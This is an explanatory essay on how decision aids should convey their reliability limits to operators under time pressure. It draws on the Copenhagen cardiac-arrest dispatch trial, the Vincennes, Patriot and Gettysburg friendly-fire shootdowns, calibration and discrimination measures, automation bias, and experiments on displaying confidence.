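# How AI systems should tell time-pressured operators what they cannot do reliably

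## What a system can say about its own limits

Decision aids are computer systems that advise people on what to do, sometimes in settings where there is very little time to act, such as a missile battery, a cockpit, an emergency department or an ambulance control room. All of them are wrong some of the time, and the operator must decide whether to act on their advice while the event is still unfolding. Information the system displays about its own reliability can help the operator tell good advice from bad, or it can take up seconds the operator needs.

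A caller in Copenhagen reports that a relative has collapsed, and during the call an alert for suspected cardiac arrest appears on the dispatcher's main screen. If the alert is right, the patient's heart has stopped. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari et al., 2021), an assessment of the software behind the alert, reports that the chance of survival drops by roughly 10% for each minute without resuscitation. If the alert is wrong, the dispatcher may send a doctor and an ambulance that another patient needs. The dispatcher has well under a minute to choose, and nothing on the screen shows whether the software handles this kind of call well.

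Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested this software in a 16-month randomized trial. Every second, the software computed the probability of cardiac arrest from everything said so far in the call, and it raised an alert when the probability passed a preset threshold. The alert did not include the probability. Dispatchers were shown the alert in half of the flagged calls, and 2,122 of those 2,581 alerts were false. When the arrest was real, dispatchers who could see the alert recognized 93.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance.

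The alert may have helped so little because dispatchers could not easily judge whether it was right in a given case. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, point out that it came with neither a level of confidence nor the part of the conversation that had triggered it, so dispatchers probably fell back on their own judgment. This explanation is plausible, but Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that nobody has studied the dispatchers' actual reasons. The trial was also a weak test of the alert. Its planners chose the number of calls expecting a ten-point gain, but recognition in the comparison group was 90.5%, so even perfect dispatchers could have gained only 9.5 points. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from November 2025, nevertheless describes AI dispatch aids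 as in use around the world.

### Four kinds of limit

A competence limit is a boundary of task, input or condition beyond which a system's output is too unreliable to act on. A self-assessment is anything the system reports about how likely its output is to be right, including a refusal to answer. The Copenhagen software gave dispatchers no self-assessment, which made a blank screen even harder to interpret than an alert. A blank screen could mean that the estimated probability of arrest was low, but also that the line was too poor to transcribe, the caller was speaking English, or the server was down.

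The most familiar thing a system can report is its confidence in its answer. The Copenhagen software already calculated a probability. Zicari et al. describe how it rises if the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious and rises again if the caller mentions blue lips, and how the two together trigger the alert. A call that barely crossed the threshold produced the same alert as one far above it. A dispatcher who could see the difference might repeat the question about breathing if the call was barely over the threshold, and start instructions for chest compressions at once if it was far above.

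A system may also have reason to suspect that its input data is stale, missing or faulty. Emergency calls have bad sound, and callers shout. An earlier version of the software analyzed background noise as well as words, and it produced many false alerts because passing buses and chairs dragged across a floor sounded like a dying patient gasping. The developers then restricted it to words. Missing data is harder to notice. The software missed more cardiac arrests when the caller was in another room or still driving to the patient, presumably because the caller could not describe how the patient looked. A warning about inputs is more useful than a low confidence score alone, because the operator can sometimes fix the problem by asking the caller to go and look.

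Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system is used on and those its developers built and tested it on. The Copenhagen developers used Danish calls from 2014. When a caller spoke English, the software matched the sounds to Danish words. This often worked well enough, but nobody could explain the failures. Zicari et al. report more missed cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect.

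Distribution shift can make a system's confidence figure wrong along with its answer. A garbled transcript may contain no mention of unconsciousness, so the computed probability of cardiac arrest stays low, and the operator sees the same result as for a well-founded "no". The warning has to come from elsewhere, such as a separate check on the language of the call. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol for the ambulance service in Wales, proposes addressing this problem before the system goes into use, by asking the developers of a similar aid, trained on English, Danish and Swedish calls, for specific evidence that it can handle calls in Welsh. That evidence will be hard to collect because cardiac arrest calls in Welsh are rare.

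A failed component is the simplest limit to report. During the Copenhagen trial, the emergency service received 226,130 calls, but the software processed only 169,049 of them, about three quarters, because its servers were too small for the load. Dispatchers did not know whether the software was running unless an alert appeared. A status light would have shown them. Reporting a failed server takes no judgment about the patient, so a system can do it with near certainty, as long as the part that reports the failure is still working.

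### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good a system's confidence figures are. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe both measures for models that predict a patient's risk of disease. They also apply to an aid's confidence in its own answers if the predicted event is "this answer is right".

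Suppose that three aids each answer the same 100 cases, and that each gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Aid | Confidence displayed | Cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| B | 95% | 80 | 76 |
| B | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| C | 99% | 80 | 76 |
| C | 90% | 20 | 4 |

Both aids are perfectly calibrated, but only aid B helps an operator decide which answers to doubt. An operator with time to double-check 20 of aid A's answers has to pick them blindly and will find about 4 of its 20 errors. An operator who double-checks aid B's 20 low-confidence answers will find 16 errors. The usual measure of this difference is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for aid A, no better than a coin toss, and 0.875 for aid B.

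Aid C ranks the cases exactly as aid B does, so its AUC is also 0.875, but the probabilities it gives are far too high. This matters when the operator has a decision threshold, a probability above which acting has a better expected result than not acting. With a threshold of 85%, the operator acts on 80 of aid B's answers, 4 of which are wrong, and on all 100 of aid C's answers, 20 of which are wrong.

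Van Calster and colleagues describe a real case of the same fault. Two models that predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, had almost the same AUC (0.771 and 0.776) in a test on 2 million British patients. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Researchers still tend to report only how well a model ranks patients by risk, which is what AUC measures. *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, a systematic review from September 2026, found that studies of AI models for heart disease commonly leave out calibration.

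A system that is well calibrated for one population is also often poorly calibrated for another. One model for blocked coronary arteries, built on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centers, gave risks that were too high and too extreme for 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Refitting it on the local patients improved its calibration, but refitting takes data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. The Copenhagen service sees 200 cardiac arrests in about three months, but a missile battery may never encounter 200 hostile aircraft.

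### Too much trust and too little

A well-calibrated figure helps only if the operator uses it. Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into two forms. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, a dispatcher might relax during a call in English because the screen shows no warning. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction, as happened when Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft.

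The opposite failure is ignoring an aid worth heeding, often after a run of false alarms. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines, Lee and See call relying on automation wrongly "misuse" and rejecting what it can do "disuse". They illustrate misuse with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in while a faulty navigation system took the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who refused automated controllers that would have helped them.

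Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They consider trust appropriate when its level matches what the automation can do. It should also have resolution, meaning it rises and falls as capability does, and specificity, meaning it attaches to a particular function at a particular moment. A dispatcher who has learned that about 18% of alerts are true, and who gives every alert an 18% chance of being true, has the right level of trust but no resolution, the same fault as aid A's.

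Experience alone will not teach dispatchers to tell strong alerts from weak ones. Lee and See describe trust as declining over time after a fault and recovering over time as well. Copenhagen had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw on average some 40 alerts during the trial, about 33 of them false. A dispatcher can learn from this to be wary of alerts in general, but not which alert to believe. Blomberg and colleagues regret that dispatchers did not comply more often. By their figures, following every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That may well be worth it. Dispatchers with appropriate trust in Lee and See's sense would catch many of the same arrests and send fewer ambulances unnecessarily, but the screen would have to distinguish strong alerts from weak ones.

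Time pressure makes a system's verdict harder to check. An operator can read the verdict at a glance, but checking it means finding a second source and comparing the two. People in a hurry attend only to the few cues that seem most important. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, notes that clinicians short of time and information often rely on rules of thumb. Competing tasks have a similar effect. In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only job was to watch an automated system caught almost all of its failures, while people with other tasks missed many, and experienced pilots did no better. In a 2010 review of automation complacency and bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both problems largely to where people put their attention, and concluded that neither expertise nor instructions reliably prevent them.

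Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) relied on AI advice somewhat more under time pressure, but Kahn and colleagues note that time constraints and stress can either reduce or worsen automation bias. In either case, operators seem to have the same few seconds both to read a message about reliability and to make the decision. Lee and See therefore hold that designers must fit the amount of information to the time available.

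### Four views of what to display

Four views compete over what the operator should see in those seconds:

- The system should state a degree of confidence with each answer, so that the operator can weigh the answer against everything else at hand.
- The system should give no answer where its own estimate of reliability is too low (abstention), and should pass the case to a person (handover).
- The system should show the evidence it has found and leave the verdict to the operator.
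- The system should display nothing about its own reliability beyond limits that people have tested and fixed in advance, such as "Danish-language calls only".

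## The Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns

Air defense crews decide from their displays whether to fire on an approaching aircraft, often within a minute. American crews got that decision wrong in three well-documented episodes. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British jet and an American one in 2003, and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet in 2024. The official inquiries allow a comparison of what each system displayed, what people already knew about its reliability, and what the crew took the display to mean.

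Newer cases do not yet allow that comparison. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (The Aviationist, 2026) relays press reports that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the shots, but investigators have published no findings. On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. In its preliminary assessment, the military blames another American aircraft, according to Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026).

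Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which matters in all three episodes, sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply from its transponder. It has several modes, some military and some that civilian aircraft also use. A correct reply in a secure military mode is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a fault in the IFF equipment or the transponder can also prevent one.

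### Vincennes, July 3, 1988

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second what the radar measured and what the consoles showed. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own assessments.

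*Vincennes* carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced radar and weapons control system. At 6:43 a.m. Greenwich time the ship opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and military jets. The flight was 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picked it up almost at once, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. The crew had reason to be nervous because Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend.

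The airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code, but at about 6:50 an operator's console registered a single reply in a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The console accepted replies only from a chosen distance, and the operator had set that distance to cover Bandar Abbas. The setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away unless the operator moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

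The military reply did not appear again, and the ship's main radar system held only the civilian code. By then the operator had announced an F-14 and the label was in the system. Crist called it "a positive, authoritative identification". Everyone who received the label saw or heard "F-14", with no sign that it rested on one reply. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, a sailor checked the flight schedule but found no matching flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

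A second confusion concerned the track number, the label that Aegis gives each contact. Cox writes that *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, tracked it as 4131. When the computer matched the two tracks, it kept 4131 for the airliner and gave 4474 to a U.S. Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. The captain, William Rogers, asked what 4474 was doing and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. This was correct, but it described the Navy jet, which was coming in to land on its carrier.

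A confidence figure would not have revealed this error. The radar had measured the Navy jet accurately, so the figure should have been high. Rogers needed to know that the track number now belonged to a different aircraft.

Fogarty's tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit it. Rogers received correct altitudes until 6:53:45, when the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the crew member who relayed information about air contacts began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this whenever there was a gap on the internal voice circuit, and by the end he was shouting. Three others also believed the aircraft was descending, though perhaps not independently.

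Crist could not explain these reports from the data, since the man's own console would have shown a climb. He pointed to fatigue, the stress of combat and what the inquiry's medical experts called "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects information that does not fit. Crowe found the altitude error the most puzzling mistake. Cox's explanation and Crist's are compatible, since one answer about the wrong aircraft could have started the belief and stress could have sustained it despite what the console showed.

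Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats. The large screens he and his senior officers used showed each contact's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. His adviser on air threats had the altitude on the console in front of him but did not look at it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything" because he had reacted to people he considered reliable.

Rogers had permission to engage the aircraft at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. He turned the firing key at 6:54:05, about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent and seven minutes after the radar first detected the plane. The missiles hit the plane at 13,500 feet, and all 290 people aboard died.

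Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. Its designers knew of this limit, and standing orders told crews what to assume instead. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the regional task force told ships to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", guidance that Crist later ordered corrected. Such a label records where an aircraft took off, but it is easy to read as a finding about what the aircraft is. Crowe thought that even without the F-14 report, the airliner would have kept a label of this kind and the crew would probably have acted no differently.

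Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate *Sides*, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, even though his ship's radar was less capable than that of *Vincennes*. According to Cox, Carlson saw the aircraft climbing steadily and detected no emissions typical of an F-14. He then had the ship's missile radar illuminate it, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, but the aircraft flew on as before. Carlson did not pass on his conclusion because he assumed that *Vincennes*, with Aegis, had a better picture than he did.

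### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Army used Patriot, a ground-based missile system, to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study, counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly jets, killing three aircrew.

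The first jet was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. A Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The jet did not reply to IFF queries, and the crew fired, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry, found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

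That symbol was much less specific than it looked. Patriot's computer classified contacts by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. Because the lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria, it could not independently confirm the symbol.

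The battery received no IFF reply from the Tornado for two reasons. First, the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit warning did not reveal. There were procedures for flying with a failed IFF, but a pilot could use them only if he knew it had failed. Second, the battery could query the encrypted mode but did not have the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery.

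How much the Patriot crew could have checked depends on how long they had, which the Ministry of Defence summary puts at about a minute and Hawley at less than ten seconds. A minute might have been enough to query a neighboring unit, but ten seconds would have allowed little more than reading the screen. The British figure is probably the better one, because the inquiry had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

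People in the Army already knew that Patriot's classifications could be wrong. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and observed training. They found that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training, tactics and standing procedures did not take it into account. Hawley lists these faults as "unacknowledged system fallibilities". Developers assumed that operators would compensate for them, but nobody ever tested whether they could.

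Hawley and the British inquiry agree that crews instead learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had strengthened that attitude. When tests exposed problems with human performance, reviewers tended to label them training issues to fix later, and mostly nobody fixed them. Hawley leaves open whether users never heard about the misclassifications or heard and did little about them. This gap matters because if crews had heard and carried on as before, telling them again on screen might have changed little.

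The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, found a similar failure to act on known faults in IFF. The encrypted mode performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

The panel also pointed out that Patriot's automatic operation was badly suited to this war. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks, but crews in Iraq faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on the crews' screens would have been friendly aircraft. The same error rate would hardly matter in a mass attack with few friendly planes in the air. Even a carefully measured reliability figure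 would therefore have misled crews in Iraq if it came from tests that resembled such an attack.

A precaution taken after the first shootdown led to the loss of the second jet, a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Patriot could then select a target but not shoot at it. Later, a false ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

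The director meant for crews to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, where only standby kept the missiles from launching, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or did not remember, in the moment, what that implied.

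The operators in this case did not know that the track did not correspond to a real missile, or that a ready launcher would fire at once. It is unclear whether Patriot could have flagged the track as doubtful, and the Defense Science Board cautions that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. A warning that a ready launcher would fire at once would not have required any estimate of reliability, because this behavior followed directly from the settings. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias.

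### Gettysburg, December 22, 2024

*Gettysburg* was the air defense command ship for the group around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. In December 2025 the Navy released a heavily redacted investigation of the shootdown, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* is the fullest account of it. The cruiser had rejoined the carrier three days before the shootdown, after operating with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

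That night the carrier's jets attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. As the jets came back to land, *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other. *Gettysburg* also tracked a third jet but did not fire at it.

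The two jets appeared to the crew as "unknown" rather than "friendly", according to Air Force Times, and the crew then identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles. Two systems, IFF and Link 16, should have marked the jets as friendly. Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its main radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble. Observers on *Gettysburg* believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

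The IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. Crew members described to investigators displays that showed old replies, replies in the newest military mode that did not appear, and replies that the system could not match with tracks from the shared radar network. Yet TWZ reports that those on duty during the shootdown did not know the IFF was not working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that new operators had just taken over, which helps to explain why they did not know. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working.

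The meaning of "unknown" depended on whether the IFF was working. Suppose a friendly jet fails to answer a working IFF system one time in 50, and a cruise missile never answers. Silence then multiplies by 50 the odds that a contact is a missile rather than a friendly jet. If the ship's own IFF has failed, jets and missiles are equally silent, so silence doesn't change the odds. The crew saw "unknown" in either case, and the Copenhagen dispatchers had the same problem with a blank screen.

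A warning light would have been harder to build for *Gettysburg* than for the overloaded servers in Copenhagen. An IFF display still showing old replies looks much like a working one, and an intermittent fault may have cleared by the time someone tests for it. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

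### Would a better message have prevented the shootdowns?

In each case somebody knew, or could easily have looked up, a fact that would have changed the meaning of the display.

| Case | What the display showed | What people already knew | What the crew concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | A climbing aircraft, with an "F-14" label that rested on one stray IFF reply | Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and operators had to adjust the IFF range by hand | An F-14 was descending to attack |
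| Patriot, Tornado | The symbol for an anti-radiation missile | Tests had revealed misclassifications, and exercises had revealed poor IFF | A missile was heading for the battery |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | A false ballistic missile track | In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires | A missile was coming and the launchers should get ready |
| *Gettysburg* | Jets tagged as "unknown" | IFF had been failing for weeks | Cruise missiles were approaching |

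This is suggestive but does not prove that telling the crews what their systems could not do reliably would have saved the aircraft. No inquiry tested other crews on the same events with a different display, and the inquiries found many other causes.

*Vincennes* is the hardest case for anyone relying on better messages, because the consoles showed the correct altitude but the key people did not read it. The two reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was still closing, had not answered warnings and was low enough to attack.

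Cox reports that Rogers had taken his ship 50 miles from its assigned station and later into Iranian waters, against standing orders, and that other officers thought his aggressiveness had created the situation. He made those choices before a clearer display could have helped him. The official inquiry was less critical of him and recommended no disciplinary action.

The British inquiry into Patriot's shootdown of the Tornado listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the route that planners had given the aircraft. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". Some operators might well have fired even if they had been warned about misclassification, because their training had taught them to trust the system and fire early. But Hawley cautions against blaming the operators too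 much, since the people who designed the system, tested it and wrote the training had made the decisive choices years before.

The Navy's public explanation of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, crew members who did not speak up forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the strike group, and barely concerns equipment. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigation itself also found that crews across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced their grasp of events. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticized the crew's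 over-reliance on the ship's technology but blamed the captain most, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

The finding that there was enough information deserves some caution, because investigators had months to assemble facts scattered across several ships and knew which ones would turn out to matter. The captain had minutes, and the crew did not know its IFF was failing. Still, the finding counts against the idea that one missing message explains the shootdown. So does the response to a very clear message after the first missile. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but Air Force Times reports that the officer leading the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

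The people who ran these inquiries wanted better information on the screen, even where they put most of the blame elsewhere. Crowe recommended that the large Aegis displays show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and the Navy later researched such displays. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Army began teaching Patriot operators how to query the system about its classifications.

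Patriot's later tests suggest that such changes are not enough by themselves. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq, along with a new command center meant to give crews a fuller picture. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents, and the lost or mismatched tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The test crews were poorly trained, so the result is weak evidence of how well the new equipment could work with better-trained crews. But a decade later Hawley was still seeing such incidents in tests of newer software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for.

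## The case for stating a degree of confidence

On *Vincennes*, the label "F-14" rested on one stray reply, but to the captain it looked as reliable as anything else on the ship's screens. People who want systems to state their confidence would have had the display show that weakness next to the label. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argue that operators usually know only a system's overall reliability, so they cannot judge whether to follow a particular piece of advice.

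Wrong advice can leave a pilot worse off than having no aid. In an earlier experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's icing status, and nine had a display that gave commands. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those without an aid, especially if the display gave commands.

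A confidence figure also lets the operator use facts that the system lacks. The system can measure how well its data fit its answer, but the operator knows how serious a mistake would be in this case and may have noticed something that no sensor detects. A probability is useful because the operator can combine it with both kinds of information using a simple rule.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

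Suppose an aid estimates the probability p that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor must decide whether to give antibiotics now or wait. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has sepsis, and C the harm of treating a patient who doesn't, both compared with waiting. Treating gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is better than waiting when

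pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + B).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that antibiotics give a septic patient 10 units of benefit and do 1 unit of harm to anyone who takes them. Then B = 10 − 1 = 9, C = 1, and the threshold is 10%.

If the aid shows 12%, the doctor should treat. Of 100 such patients, 12 gain 9 units each and 88 lose 1 each, for a net gain of 20. At 60%, the net gain is 500. The doctor will feel much surer at 60%, but should treat in both cases. As long as the gain and loss from treatment stay fixed, a light that comes on at 10% is as useful for this decision as an exact percentage, and quicker to read.

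If the doctor has a third option, such as ordering a blood test and deciding when the result comes back, three levels of confidence with well-placed boundaries are enough. The expected result of each option is a straight line when plotted against p, so the best choice changes at most twice as p rises.

Fixed levels stop working when the stakes change. Suppose another patient has weak kidneys, so the same drug would do 5 units of harm instead of 1. B falls to 5, C rises to 5, and the threshold is now 50%.

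| Probability of sepsis | Net result of treating 100 patients, drug harm 1 | Net result of treating 100 patients, drug harm 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −50 | −450 |
| 12% | +20 | −380 |
| 60% | +500 | +100 |

The doctor should now treat at 60% and wait at 12%, but a light set to come on at 10% would be on in both cases. Showing the exact percentage would let the doctor tell them apart. If the stakes change from day to day but are the same for every case on a given day, people can change the threshold in advance, as a missile crew might when it expects a mass attack. But when the stakes differ from case to case and only the operator knows how, the operator needs the percentage, or at least a warning with more levels.

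The operator may also have evidence of their own. Suppose an aid picks one of two answers, and the operator then sees something that is three times as likely if the aid is wrong as if it is right. If the aid's confidence was 60%, the odds that it is right fall from 60:40 to 60:120, a probability of 33%, and the operator should reverse the answer. If its confidence was 90%, the odds fall from 90:10 to 90:30, and the aid is still 75% likely to be right. Without the confidence figure, the operator can't tell whether the observation is strong enough to overrule the aid.

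This calculation works only if the operator's evidence is independent of the aid's, and the Tornado's silence on IFF was not. It also assumes that the confidence figure is accurate, which is a separate question for language models.

### Experiments with pilots and students

McGuirl and Sarter tested the idea on 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its current confidence. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes the display as a trend, with the present level alongside its recent history.

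Pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they were better at judging the aid's accuracy. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which reports a later experiment and discusses these results, these pilots were less likely to follow the aid when its advice was wrong.

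Stating confidence had a drawback when the aid was unsure but right. The 2024 paper reports that the aid was correct on 89% of trials when it showed high confidence and on only 25% when it showed low confidence. Many pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice. That is a good strategy given those numbers, but it means rejecting the one in four low-confidence answers that were correct.

These numbers also make the experiment an unusually favorable test. If an aid has only two possible answers and one is right 25% of the time, its designers should have it give the other. A well-built two-answer aid will therefore always be at least 50% confident in the answer it gives. When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, low confidence is a reason to look for more evidence, but never by itself a reason to do the opposite.

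The 2024 experiment came closer to that situation and showed no such benefit. It gave 131 students up to 25 seconds to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. An aid recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly confident", which they learned meant it was right 90% of the time, or "somewhat confident", which meant 60%. On average, these students were no more accurate and no faster than the others, and they did not find the work easier.

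The labels did affect participants' decisions. When the aid was only somewhat confident, participants rejected more of its wrong recommendations but also more of its right ones, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They also took longer over these decisions and found them harder.

The decision threshold helps explain this result. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, a student with no other evidence should accept any recommendation that is more than 50% likely to be right, and recommendations with either label met that threshold. The two labels were about equally common, so a student who accepted everything would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a student who rejected every "somewhat confident" recommendation. The labels could improve accuracy only by showing students which recommendations to check. Students slowed down on the "somewhat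 confident" ones but got no better at telling right advice from wrong.

So the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Stating confidence helped when the two confidence levels called for different actions, and did little when both called for the same one. The participants' expertise may also matter, since instructor pilots know far more about flying than students know about uncrewed vehicles, and so have more evidence of their own to check the aid against.

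How much a stated probability helps depends on its accuracy as well as its presentation. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a 2020 study, gave people probabilities of dangerous weather along a flight path. It measured the error in their own probability estimates as the squared gap between estimate and outcome. The most accurate version of the tool cut this error by 41% compared with no tool, but a version about as accurate as today's weather forecasts cut it by only 7%. Even with the tool, people's estimates were much less well calibrated than the probabilities they were shown.

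### Alarms with several levels

Engineers have tried a simpler form of stated confidence for decades. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, but a likelihood alarm has three or more levels, such as green, amber and red, that show how probable the danger is. In principle, a busy operator can respond to red immediately and finish the task at hand before looking into amber.

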